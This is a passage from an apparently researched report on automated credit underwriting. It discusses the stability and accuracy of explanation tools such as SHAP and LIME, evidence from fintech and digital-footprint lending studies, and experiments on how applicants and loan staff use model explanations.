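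That applicant was not typical of the German data, where the same input ranked first for each person in about 96% of runs with one type of neural network. But in a larger US data set with the same type of network, the leading input differed in 43% of pairs of runs. A sampling method designed to better represent the data reduced this to 32%. Explanations could be unstable even when the model was very confident in its prediction.

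These percentages probably overstate the problem for notices. They include borrowers whom a lender would have approved, and Hwang and colleagues ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt the borrower, so some of the changes involve inputs that helped. A lender can make its reasons repeatable by using the same reference borrowers every time, but that doesn't make them accurate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random samples with cluster averages, the lists became much steadier, but most of the top-three lists in the larger data set differed noticeably from those calculated with all the training data.

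LIME can be unstable for a different reason, because it generates random neighbours for each applicant. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) tested it on a boosted-tree credit model built on Italian credit bureau data. LIME gave a borrower consistent explanations when its settings were well chosen, but a completely different explanation on each run when they were badly chosen. Stability also depends on the type of model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME's stability score on the German data was 0.79 for a random forest and between 0.64 and 0.71 for three kinds of boosted trees, with higher scores meaning steadier explanations.

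Explanations also become less stable when defaults are rare. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) used UK mortgage records from 2016 to 2020 to create data sets with smaller and smaller shares of defaulters. They found that LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable as the share fell, and got similar results with two public data sets. A mortgage lender with few defaults may therefore need to check the reasons it gives more carefully than a lender whose borrowers default often.

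### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Some disagreement has nothing to do with the explanation tool. Suppose a lender has these constructed records of 1,000 past borrowers.

| Problems on file | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 28 |
| Late payments only | 100 | 10 |
| Heavy card use only | 100 | 10 |
| Both | 100 | 30 |

A model based only on late payments estimates a 20% risk for people who have them and 4.75% for everyone else. A model based only on card use gives the same two estimates to heavy and light users. Both models have an AUC of 0.67. With a cut-off of 10%, each would refuse 200 of the 1,000 borrowers, but only 100 people would be refused by both.

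Both models refuse an applicant who has both problems. The notice would give "recent late payments" as the reason under the first model and "high use of available card credit" under the second, and each reason would be true of its model. If the bureau had recorded the late payments by mistake, only the first notice would lead the applicant to check them, and correcting the file would win a loan only from the lender that uses the first model.

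A real lender would use both inputs, but a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs can divide the weight among them in many ways. Random events such as job losses make it harder to tell from repayment records which division is best. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) makes this point about noisy data in general. In the FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation, XGBoost and the larger neural network were almost equally accurate. But when the best kind of Shapley tool explained both models' scores for the same person, only 30% of the named inputs matched.

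Retraining can have a similar effect. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* describes 100 XGBoost models fitted to the Taiwanese card data with identical settings but different random seeds. Their AUCs all fell between 0.774 and 0.781. The credit limit was the most important input in 96 of the models and second in the other four. Inputs of middling importance varied much more in rank, and one held 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. These rankings are across all customers. An input that ranks 30th overall can still be the main reason for refusing a particular person, so individual notices could change more than the stable top rankings suggest.

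The law requires a lender to give the reasons from the model it used, so the lender doesn't have to reconcile them with another model's. It also can't send an average of the reasons from several good models, because the average may not match any one model's reasons for refusing the applicant. But before it starts lending, it can choose a readable model from among equally accurate ones, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends. It would then avoid the errors of a post hoc tool, though it would still have to choose a reference profile.

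### A vendor's test

Zest AI, which sells underwriting models and took part in the evaluation, published a test of its own method in *Model Explainability* (2025). The test covers whole reason codes, which the FinRegLab and Stanford researchers could not test. Much like the check FinRegLab suggests, it replaces the inputs behind a stated reason with approved borrowers' values. In the company's example, an applicant called Marie has a 58% risk of default, and the main reason for refusing her is recent delinquencies. Without them, her risk falls to 27% and that reason drops off the list.

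On a real model, replacing the inputs behind a reason with an approved borrower's values improved the average score by 15% to 53%, depending on the reason, and the reasons fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking. This test is easy to pass because most refused applicants would score better with an approved borrower's values on almost anything. If the method also uses approved borrowers as its reference group, a reason will fall in the ranking almost automatically once its inputs resemble theirs. Zest AI doesn't report how many applicants it tested, or whether replacing the inputs behind reasons left off the notice improved scores less, as it should.

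Zest AI also writes that no other approach did better than Shapley-based ones in the FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation. That is true of the look-alike test, but LIME did better in the change test on the logistic regression.

A company that controls the model and the explanation tool can also make post hoc explanations misleading on purpose.

### Language models

There is less evidence about reasons written by language models. In the test on LendingClub loans discussed earlier, AlMarri and colleagues found that three small models often misdescribed what drove their own credit scores. Li notes that language models used as explainers can invent facts and can give very different explanations when the prompt changes. Li designed the system described earlier to reduce these problems, but did not test it on loans.

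The risk depends on what the lender uses the language model for. If another tool chooses the reasons and the language model only puts them into plain English, the lender can compare each letter with the original list of reasons and reject any letter that adds or drops one. If the language model chooses the reasons, fluent wording is no evidence that they are right, and the lender would have to test them by changing inputs, as with any other tool.

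### What validation can settle

Practitioners reply that some variation is normal. FinRegLab argues in its 2026 framework, written with large banks, that many of these problems also arose with earlier kinds of models and that lenders can manage them. Zest AI adds that lenders already use software to generate reason codes for simple models. They have a point, since in the earlier example the same scorecard and applicant produced a different top reason when the lender changed the average it used for comparison, and US rules accept either list of reasons.

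This reply covers differences that come from a choice the lender can state and defend, such as its reference group, but not a top reason that changes because the software drew a different random sample. An applicant can't learn anything from such a change, and a lender can prevent it.

To validate an explanation tool, a lender can run it repeatedly to see whether the reasons change, and compare the reasons it lists with those it leaves out. The lender can also try the tool on a scorecard, where the correct point differences are known once the reference profile is fixed. If the tool gets those differences wrong, it shouldn't be used to explain a neural network. The lender should repeat these checks when the mix of applicants changes. Li proves that if a simplified explanation is wrong about some kind of applicant, a shift towards such applicants can expose errors that were too rare to notice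 in the original tests.

Tests cannot determine which reference group a lender should use, or how the lender should divide responsibility between two overlapping inputs. Switching between two defensible reference groups can change the top reason, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, even if the tool is perfectly accurate. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) suggests that regulators define the key qualities of explanation tools. If regulators also specified a reference group, two lenders with the same model would have less freedom to give the same applicant different reasons. Until then, a lender can at least choose its method before seeing the resulting notices, and record why it chose that method.

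## What studies of working digital lenders show

Controlled tests can show whether an explanation tool describes a model correctly, but not what happens to borrowers when a lender uses the model, so researchers have studied the records of working lenders. They found that fast lending does not necessarily lead to more defaults, and that data from phones and websites can predict default about as well as credit bureau data. The evidence that such lending reaches people whom other lenders refuse is more mixed. Some of the new data also produce reasons for a decision that are true but of little use to the applicant.

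### Faster mortgages, slower payouts

US mortgages take so long to process that researchers can measure the effect of technology in days. Fuster, Plosser and colleagues used records of nearly all US mortgages from 2010 to mid-2016 in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2018). They counted a lender as "fintech" if applicants could get a pre-approval entirely online, which they checked by starting applications with 135 lenders. These lenders' market share rose from 2% to 8% over the period.

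The researchers compared similar loans in the same neighbourhood and month. Fintech lenders took 9.2 days less than traditional lenders to process home-purchase mortgages and 14.6 days less to process refinanced mortgages. The average for each type was just over 50 days. When the number of applications nationwide doubled, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders and 7.5 days longer at fintech lenders.

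Borrowers choose their own lender, so those who go online may be the ones who send in their paperwork promptly. Fuster and colleagues reasoned that if fintech lenders had taken these quick customers, other lenders should have slowed down most for the kinds of borrowers who tend to go online. In their simplest test, other lenders did slow down, but by less than a day, about a tenth of the speed gap between fintech and other lenders. With finer controls for lender and location, the effect reversed. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, although a comparison across lenders can't rule it out.

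On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which mainly serves lower-income borrowers, fintech lenders had a default rate about 35% lower than other lenders in the same areas, and about 25% lower after adjusting for credit scores. This is good evidence against the suspicion that fast lenders are careless. It doesn't show that their technology made anyone more likely to repay, because careful borrowers may prefer to apply online. Human underwriters still worked on these loans, so the findings apply only loosely to refusals issued in seconds.

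In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023) studied how the speed of a loan affects repayment at an online lender in Mexico. The lender paid out approved loans in batches, two to four times a day, and borrowers didn't know about the batches. Those who applied just too late for one batch waited on average 9.8 hours longer for their money than those who applied just in time. Chance mostly decided who made the earlier batch, so the researchers could attribute a difference in repayment to the delay.

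The main sample had 11,512 loans of about $75 to $150, due within 7 to 30 days, at annual rates of up to 479%. Borrowers failed to repay 26.7% of them. The extra wait raised the repayment rate by 5.6 percentage points, so of 1,000 such loans, about 211 would default instead of 267. In a simple comparison of fast and slow loans, however, each additional hour of waiting went with slightly worse repayment, possibly because applications with mistakes take longer to process and come from riskier borrowers.

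The lender had not recorded the cut-off times, so Burlando and colleagues reconstructed them from clusters of payouts. They also left out loans from the 20 minutes after each estimated cut-off, where slow applications were over-represented. The result held when they changed that window. The effect was about as large among first-time borrowers alone, but it could have been due to chance.

The delay mainly affected married borrowers whose money arrived the next day. Burlando and colleagues suspect that some of these borrowers talked to their spouse or reconsidered how to spend the money. The lender had already approved these loans, so the study concerns the speed of the payout, not the decision. A lender could tell applicants the result in seconds and still hold the money overnight. Holding it might hurt someone who needs cash for an emergency, and the researchers consider the overall effect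 on borrowers' welfare ambiguous.

### Predicting default from phones and websites

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, examined 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop ships goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase is a small loan, averaging about €318. Around 1% of customers defaulted, meaning they still hadn't paid after three reminders.

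The shop requested a credit bureau score for each customer and recorded ten facts that almost any website can collect. These facts, which Berg and colleagues call a digital footprint, include the customer's device, operating system and email provider, the hour of the purchase, whether the customer arrived through an advert, and whether they mistyped their email address.

*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) uses data from a telecom company in a middle-income South American country that had moved 7,068 customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which gave each about $30 of credit a month. The researchers used records of calls and texts from before the switch to calculate about 5,500 measures of behaviour, such as whether phone use followed a monthly cycle, as it might for someone with a salary. The records showed times, durations,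 locations and the other party, but not what anyone said or wrote. About 11% of customers defaulted, meaning they paid more than 15 days late.

| Lender | Borrowers | AUC with credit bureau data | AUC with the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German shop | With a bureau score | 0.683 | 0.696 |
| German shop | Without a bureau score | – | 0.722 |
| South American telecom | With a bureau record | 0.51–0.57 | 0.61–0.76 |
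| South American telecom | Without a bureau record | – | 0.63–0.77 |

The ranges for the telecom cover several models. The German figures come from the purchases the researchers used to fit the models. On purchases held out for testing, Berg and colleagues found an AUC of 0.688 for customers without a bureau score and 0.683 for those with one.

In Germany, the bureau score and the footprint had a correlation of only about 10%, and a model with both reached an AUC of 0.736. In South America, bureau data added little to the phone records. Many credit files there were thin, and only 59% of customers had any company currently reporting an account. A lender should therefore expect the value of new data to depend on how good its existing data are.

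The telecom provides a better test than the German shop. The shop refused to let customers pay later if their predicted risk, based on the bureau score and the footprint together, was above 10%, so Berg and colleagues could compare the two predictors only among customers who had passed. The telecom accepted people from across the range of credit records to learn which customers would pay, including 41% with nearly the worst possible bureau score. Björkegren and Grissen could therefore work out the effect of stricter rules. If the company had accepted only the safer half of customers with credit records, 9.7% would have defaulted with the bureau's ranking and 8.3% with the ranking based on phone records.

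Even so, the people studied used their phones a lot and had agreed to switch plans. They may also have had a stronger motive to pay a phone bill than a bank loan, because the phone company could cut off their service. During the data collection, Grissen worked for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a credit-scoring company that was a partner in the research.

Chinese technology companies provide similar evidence. One major telecom began financing handsets in some provinces in August 2017. Among buyers with no credit bureau history, those ranked in the riskiest tenth by a score based on calls, texts and data use were 8.8 to 17.6 times as likely to default as those in the safest tenth. All of these buyers had received financing, so the result doesn't show how well the score would rank people the company turned away. MYbank has lent to millions of small businesses, which shows that automated lending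 can work at that scale, but not how many of those firms a traditional bank would have refused.

These studies measure how well data predict repayment among people who got credit. They don't show that a phone habit causes default, or that a lender with better predictions will approve more people.

### Refused for a typing error

Bauer and colleagues link the loss of transparency in credit scoring to flexible models that combine many inputs. The German footprint has only ten inputs, and Berg and colleagues analysed it with logistic regression. Such a model is easy to read, but reasons drawn from it might still baffle applicants.

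Among customers with a bureau score, 4.3% of those with an Android device and a Yahoo email address defaulted. The rate was 0.36% for those with a Mac and an address from T-Online, an internet provider with a more affluent clientele. A mistyped email address multiplied the odds of default by about 5.25 when the rest of the footprint stayed the same. For the Android and Yahoo customer, a mistake would raise the odds from about 0.045 (0.043 / 0.957) to 0.236, a default risk of 19%.

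| Customer | Estimated default risk | Pay later, with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mac, T-Online, address typed correctly | 0.4% | Yes |
| Mac, T-Online, address mistyped | 1.9% | Yes |
| Android, Yahoo, address typed correctly | 4.3% | Yes |
| Android, Yahoo, address mistyped | 19.1% | No |

This is a rough reconstruction, because the shop also used the bureau score and the other parts of the footprint. If a US lender used such a model to refuse the last customer, its principal reasons would be the operating system, the email provider and the typing error. The lender would have to disclose these reasons even if they looked odd, and the notice would be specific and accurate about the model.

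Such a notice would serve few of its other purposes. The customer can't dispute the phone or the email provider, because the lender has recorded both correctly. Retyping the address would lower the estimated risk to 4.3% and win approval, but it wouldn't make the customer any more able to pay. Switching to a Mac and a T-Online contract would also be enough for approval, but it would leave the customer with less money to pay for the furniture.

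Berg and colleagues think the operating system predicts default partly because it reflects income. They cite research that found owning an Apple mobile device to be one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. If they are right, the customer might want to correct the lender's guess about their income with a payslip. But the model never used income, so a lender that gave "insufficient income" as the reason would misdescribe its decision. The typing error is harder to explain. Part of its effect could be mechanical, since the shop sends its first reminder only by email.

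Disclosure could also make the data less useful. Berg and colleagues separated inputs that cost money to change, such as the device, from those that don't, such as the hour of the purchase. The second group predicted default better, with an AUC of 0.672 against 0.610. Customers who learned the reasons for a decision could try to improve their scores by shopping in the afternoon and checking their spelling. The researchers argue that many people would find it hard to watch their habits at every purchase. They also found that a model built on the first months of data still worked at the end of 2016, which suggests that customers had not yet learned to game it, though the test covered little more than a year. The researchers worry that if people did adapt, they would have to manage their everyday behaviour online, much as people once wore an expensive suit to visit the bank.

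Phone records raise the same problem with far more inputs. Björkegren and Grissen chose measures with an intuitive link to repayment, partly because lenders distrust black boxes. For example, they reasoned that people whose calls are returned may have stronger social connections. That makes sense to a developer, but a refused applicant can do little to get friends to call back more often.

Other alternative data don't have this defect. An applicant can understand a record of missed rent, dispute it if it is wrong and improve it by paying on time. Lenders that want to give useful reasons therefore have to consider which data they collect as well as which model they build. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant information about a consumer's finances, so a lender there might now struggle to justify using an applicant's email provider.

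### Who gets credit that others refuse

Regulators have often supported new data and models in the hope that more people will get credit. Richard Cordray, a former director of the CFPB, said that alternative data promised to open up credit for millions more consumers. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve's top regulator, Michelle Bowman, said that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology, according to *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). Barr (2026), another Federal Reserve governor, was less sure in *Will artificial intelligence broadly raise living standards*, telling a conference on financial inclusion that AI might help lower- and middle-income workers most or might widen inequality.

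The most direct evidence for the hopeful view comes from Upstart, whose model uses education, job history and other alternative data. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) uses Upstart's records of both funded and refused applicants to compare the model's decisions with those of a "traditional" model without such data. Upstart had developed the traditional model in coordination with the CFPB for reports to regulators.

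The published version of *Invisible Primes* reports that Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the applicants with low credit scores whom traditional models reject, and offers them lower interest rates. The main beneficiaries are people with short credit histories who are likely to repay. A switch to alternative data would hurt some other applicants. Di Maggio and colleagues found that those whom only the traditional model would accept tended to be older and have longer credit histories, and were less likely to have a college degree.

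The researchers also separated the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. The traditional model was a logistic regression, and Upstart's was a random forest. When the researchers gave the logistic regression the alternative data, it produced about two thirds of the improvement in AUC. A lender could therefore get most of the benefit and keep a readable model, although it might then have to mention an applicant's education in its refusal notices.

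A comparison with a model's predictions can't show that any particular bank would have refused these people. The 2022 draft adds a second benchmark, a large bank's simpler model, which would have turned down everyone with a credit score below 660. Real applicants could also have tried a lender with looser rules. Carmichael worked at Upstart, which supplied the data under an agreement intended to keep the research independent. Banking Dive reported that in Upstart's own tests, its model made approval 32% more likely for applicants under 25 and 13% more likely for those earning less than $50,000 a year.

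Di Maggio and colleagues used two of Upstart's fixed rules to test whether its loans helped borrowers. Upstart automatically refused anyone whose debt payments exceeded half of their income or who had filed for bankruptcy in the past 36 months. People just on either side of each cutoff are much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the loan. Those who got a loan ended up in better financial health. This supports the claim that credit caused the improvement for people near the cutoffs, who are heavily indebted or have recently been bankrupt. The evidence is weaker for people with short credit histories, who gain most from the alternative data.

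The German shop provides evidence of a different kind, because it began using the footprint on a known date, 19 October 2015.

| Purchases | Accepted before | Accepted after | Default before | Default after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly €100–1,100; bureau score and footprint added | 96.7% | 90.0% | 2.54% | 1.19% |
| Mostly above €1,100; footprint added to bureau score | 39.0% | 40.1% | 3.62% | 2.33% |
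| Customers without a bureau score; footprint replaced a score for their address | About 10% | About 10% | 11.65% | 6.44% |

Only the lower two rows isolate the footprint's effect. Of 1,000 customers in the second row, the shop would have accepted 390 before the change, with about 14 defaults, and 401 afterwards, with about nine. Something else that changed at the same time could explain the difference, but this is less likely because nothing changed for the third of customers with the best bureau scores, whose applications the footprint rarely affected.

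Total access to credit hardly grew. Some customers with low bureau scores and good digital footprints could now pay later, while others with middling scores and poor footprints no longer could. Customers without a bureau score may have gained more than the table shows. The shop considered their old default rate unsustainable, and Berg and colleagues think it would otherwise have stopped offering them credit.

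Fuster and colleagues found little evidence that fintech mortgage lenders were better than other lenders at reaching people with poor access to credit. The fintech lenders mostly sold their loans through government-backed programmes, whose standards probably limited their ability to lend to people others refused.

Digital loans have spread much further in Kenya, where 27% of the population had taken one by 2018, according to figures that Björkegren and Grissen cite. Kenya's first digital loan, M-Shwari, started in 2012 with a simple scoring rule based on people's use of mobile money. Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack compared people just above and just below the score required for a loan, a design that can isolate the effect of being offered credit. As Kanziga and colleagues summarise the findings, 34% of eligible people borrowed, and the loans added to other credit instead of replacing it. Eligible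 households were also about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essential expenses after a bad shock. The estimate applies to people near the required score, and someone far below it might have struggled to repay.

Default rates vary widely between digital lenders. Burlando and colleagues cite rates of 7% in Kenya and Nigeria and 15% in Malawi, compared with 27% at the Mexican lender they studied. That lender reports defaulters to a credit bureau, so borrowers who can't repay one loan may lose access to the next. The number of people approved is therefore an incomplete measure of inclusion.

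### How much people still do

Upstart reported that 91% of its loans in the first half of 2026 were fully automated. Most rate inquiries never led to a loan, so the fully automated loans amount to roughly 17 of every 100 inquiries. Upstart did not report in its filing how people and software divided the work on inquiries that didn't become loans, which include the refusals.

Lenders that advertise instant credit may rely on staff after the decision. The Mexican lender told visitors they could get a loan in "minutes", and its website pre-approved them in a single session. But an employee then phoned first-time borrowers to verify their identity, and another step waited until someone sent the next batch to the bank. On average, first-time borrowers waited 24 hours and repeat borrowers waited nine hours. In the US, Quicken Loans could approve a mortgage application in as little as eight minutes,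 according to Fuster and colleagues, while most lenders took weeks to complete a mortgage.

So far, lenders have used AI agents in underwriting mainly to prepare loan files. Software was already doing some of this work a decade ago. The mortgage lenders in the study by Fuster and colleagues used it to read uploaded documents, compare them with employment and property records, and flag anything missing. An agent can also ask the applicant for the missing page, but neither the agent nor the older software decides on the loan.

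*AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by October 2026 banks were letting AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. This brings the software closer to the decision, although bankers still meet to consider the loan. FinRegLab had reported in April that banks did not widely use generative AI for underwriting itself. AI agents that refuse consumers credit on their own therefore seem much rarer than agents that help staff, but lenders don't publish comparable counts.

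An agent that only gathers documents can still cause a refusal. If it misreads a monthly income of $4,200 as $2,400, the lender may refuse the loan based on an ordinary scorecard. The explanation "Income insufficient" would accurately describe how the scorecard reached its result, and would pass every test. The applicant could spot the mistake only if the lender disclosed the income it had used, which US law doesn't generally require.

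When software drafts the credit memo, the bank can give accurate reasons for a refusal only if it knows whether the banker made their own judgment or merely signed. If the banker read the memo, checked the accounts and refused the loan for their own reasons, the bank has to state those reasons. If the banker merely signed, the real reasons are whatever led the software to its recommendation, and the memo may not describe them correctly even if it reads well.

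## What applicants and lending staff do with explanations

An accurate explanation helps a refused applicant only if they can act on it. In a large online experiment, most people spotted a wrong entry in an applicant's data whichever explanation they read, but those who learned more about how the model worked were less likely to question its bad decisions. In experiments with working lenders, staff sometimes improved on a model's decisions and sometimes made worse ones. Researchers know much less about what applicants do after a real refusal.

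### Spotting a wrong refusal

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested explanations on 8,860 UK adults for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). All participants were given the same five made-up credit applications and imagined that they were the applicant. For each application, they saw the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation, then chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

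The decisions came from a small decision tree that the researchers had built from real credit files. It made three mistakes:

- It refused one applicant because its data included a debt collection account, although the profile showed none.
- It refused another only because of recent debt collection accounts, although this person earned £180,000 and was using just 11% of their available credit.
- It refused a third, who earned £280,000, without taking income into account.

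The researchers randomly gave each person one of four explanations. A data overview listed every item the algorithm could have used, its source and its average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used it. A factor list showed only the items the algorithm considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. The third explanation combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows how many people judged each decision correctly with three of the four explanations.

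| Decision | Data overview | Combined | Combined, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on a single factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51% | 36% | 31% |

The factor list had similar effects to the combined version. It raised correct answers by about 2 percentage points in the case with wrong data and lowered them by 6 and 11 points in the last two cases. People with the data overview accepted the correct refusal as often as everyone else, so they were not simply more suspicious.

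Belton and colleagues suspect that people who know the rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense, though they did not design the experiment to test this. People who saw the rule were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76%, against 72% with the data overview), and more of them thought they had enough information (78% against 62%). A lender that chose its explanations by asking customers which they found sufficient could therefore pick the one that left them worst at judging decisions.

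Participants' high success rate at spotting wrong data probably overstates how often real applicants would catch it. Participants could see both the true profile and the algorithm's data, while a US notice need not state the values the lender used. An applicant who has never had a debt collection account would spot the error in a notice that cited "collection action", but one whose income the lender had misread would see only "income insufficient" and might believe it.

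The other two mistakes are more debatable. The researchers called a refusal wrong if they had predicted that the person would not miss a payment, but a real lender might have good reasons to refuse someone with recent debt collections, whatever their income. Each kind of mistake also appeared in only one case. The experiment can't show how much better any explanation is than none, because no group judged the decisions without one.

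### What readers understand

Belton and colleagues also asked factual questions about a correct refusal. With the data overview, 86% of people knew that having fewer debt collection accounts would improve the chance of approval, and the other explanations raised this by at most 2 percentage points. Being told which factors mattered made more difference when people had to name the most important one, which 67% did correctly with the data overview and about 84% with the other explanations. Far fewer people understood that the algorithm's role was to flag high-risk applicants for manual review. Only 46% chose that answer with the data overview and 34% with the rule, so most people in those two groups may not have realised that a person could still look at the case.

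Lumadjeng and colleagues tested their simplified models on 36 people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers. Between 92% and 100% of the answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, even when the model was a short equation with exponents. Participants found the simpler rules easier, but disagreed about which they would use in practice. In 57% of cases, finance professionals chose the rule that lists only the direction of each effect, while AI researchers chose a scorecard or a tally in 72%. Nobody had told them how accurate each version was, and the scorecard and the tally were the least accurate on the loan data. These are the stated preferences of a few specialists, who may read a rule very differently from someone who has been refused a loan.

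The evidence on whether explanations make decisions seem fair is mixed. According to Belton and colleagues, a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues found that the situation in which an organisation used machine learning affected people's sense of justice more than the style of explanation did. A small experiment by Dodge and colleagues, with 160 participants, found that the type of explanation did influence perceived fairness. A lender can't use perceived fairness to show that its decisions are fair, because an explanation might make a bad decision look reasonable.

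### Showing borrowers their credit scores

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) describes a field experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans from the US lender Sallie Mae. The treatment group received quarterly emails saying that they could log in and see their FICO score. Sallie Mae reported that these emails made borrowers 65% more likely to view their score.

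The emails led to statistically significant reductions in late payments and increases in borrowers' scores, though with so many people even a very small effect would be statistically significant. In a survey, borrowers who had received the emails were also less likely to overestimate their scores, so the emails may have corrected some people's overoptimism.

Sallie Mae also announced that customers who often checked their scores tended to have higher ones. This is much weaker evidence, because careful borrowers may check more often. The experiment avoids this problem by comparing people who got the emails with people who didn't, whether or not they looked at their scores.

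However, an applicant who learns that they scored 587 knows only roughly where they stand. They can't tell whether late payments, card use or something else lowered the score, or which entry to dispute. The AEA RCT Registry entry for the experiment describes messages that were added to some of the emails. One version told borrowers that lenders would assess their risk when they applied for a card, a car loan or a mortgage, and another told them that many of their peers were improving their finances. Such messages can motivate people without telling them what lowered their scores.

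The borrowers also already had a loan, so they could improve their credit by paying it on time, whatever had lowered their score. Someone refused a first loan may have no loan or other credit account to pay on time. The experiment is good evidence that regular reminders about credit can change behaviour, but it did not test the effect of giving people reasons for a refusal.

### From a notice to a corrected file

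None of these studies followed refused applicants to see whether a notice led them to correct an error or get a loan later. Belton and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, wrote that little was known about how different explanations help consumers contest incorrect decisions. Participants in their study only had to click to challenge a decision, whereas a real applicant has to request a credit report, find the wrong entry, dispute it and apply again, and may give up at any of these steps.

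None of these experiments asked people to choose a next step after reading a counterfactual explanation, the form the CJEU suggested might be adequate. The closest test showed people the exact decision rule, from which they could work out what would have changed the result. Seeing the rule made people worse at challenging bad decisions, but it might still help someone who only wants to know how to qualify.

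A lender could test whether more detailed notices help refused applicants by randomly sending some the usual notice and others a version that also states the values used in the decision, such as monthly income. It could then count how many people in each group corrected an error, reapplied and were approved. Counting disputes alone would not be enough, because a clearer notice might prevent pointless disputes as well as prompt justified ones.

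### When staff can overrule the model

Many lenders let staff change a model's decision. Whether this helps seems to depend on what the staff know and what they stand to gain.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, studied trade credit, in which suppliers let business customers pay later. The suppliers used an outside company's model to make monthly credit decisions. Costello and colleagues worked with that company to add a slider to its software that let a randomly chosen half of the suppliers adjust the score using their own judgment. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that when suppliers departed from the credit line the model recommended, late payments later fell more and customers placed bigger orders. A supplier that deals with a customer every month may know things the model doesn't, an advantage an online lender usually lacks when reviewing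 a stranger's application.

*Rise of the Machines* (2024) reports a randomised experiment on car loans at a large lender, in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had default rates 6.8% lower. People did as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. This is a problem for lenders that approve easy cases automatically and send difficult ones to staff. The difference was also larger near cut-offs where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. The paper's slides cite earlier research showing that loan officers have incentives to manipulate an applicant's data to get a loan approved.

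The two results are compatible. The car lender's underwriters were compared with an algorithm, while the suppliers could adjust a model's score. People who do worse than a model on their own can still improve on its score when they have information it lacks.

Evidence from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, fits this explanation. Its staff made every decision until 2020, and an AI model then decided alone until mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have decided after seeing the model's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that officers added more profit beyond the model's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, such as an owner's explanation of a lawsuit or a dip in cash flow. They added less when their interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. The researchers did not assign information to officers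 at random, so the officers who used more of it may also have been better at their jobs.

Staff may also need encouragement to disagree with the AI. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

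### What this means for a right to human review

EU law lets many refused applicants have a person review the decision. These experiments suggest that the review will add little if the reviewer sees only what the model saw. A reviewer who also reads an account of the model's logic might, like the participants in the FCA experiment, confirm that the software followed its rule without asking whether the rule suits the case.

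The applicant can give the reviewer relevant information that the scorecard lacked. Suppose the applicant with 587 points explains that both late payments happened while their employer was late with wages, and sends bank statements to prove it. The right to give one's point of view may therefore matter as much as the right to a human reviewer. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result, and shouldn't earn a bonus for approving more loans or for upholding refusals.

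This is an inference, because none of these experiments studied reviews that applicants had requested. Most also measured success by profits, repayment or sales, and a review can correct an unfair refusal without noticeably changing any of these. The slider and car-loan experiments varied who made the decision but not what explanation they saw, so these experiments can't show whether reasons help a reviewer more than a score alone.

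The FCA's research on UK consumers found that 16% used AI for their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain, simplify or compare information rather than to hand over decisions. This is weak evidence about whether people want a human to review a refused loan. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of a global survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the survey's conclusion that "traditional manual oversight" is a poor fit for the technology, partly because automation makes errors harder to detect. Neither finding shows whether human reviewers catch mistakes.

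### How well firms understand their models

A reviewer also depends on what the lender knows about its own model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the FCA, covered 118 banks, insurers, lenders and other firms. Among those using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, largely because they had bought models from other companies, and 34% claimed complete understanding. Many firms lacked full understanding even though they had explanation tools. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method to explain it, and 64% used Shapley values.

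The same survey found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that only 2% were fully autonomous. These are percentages of uses, not of decisions, so they don't show what proportion of credit refusals a person looks at. For example, if a bank used 50 AI systems and only one was fully autonomous, that system would make up 2% of the bank's uses even if it decided a million loan applications a year.

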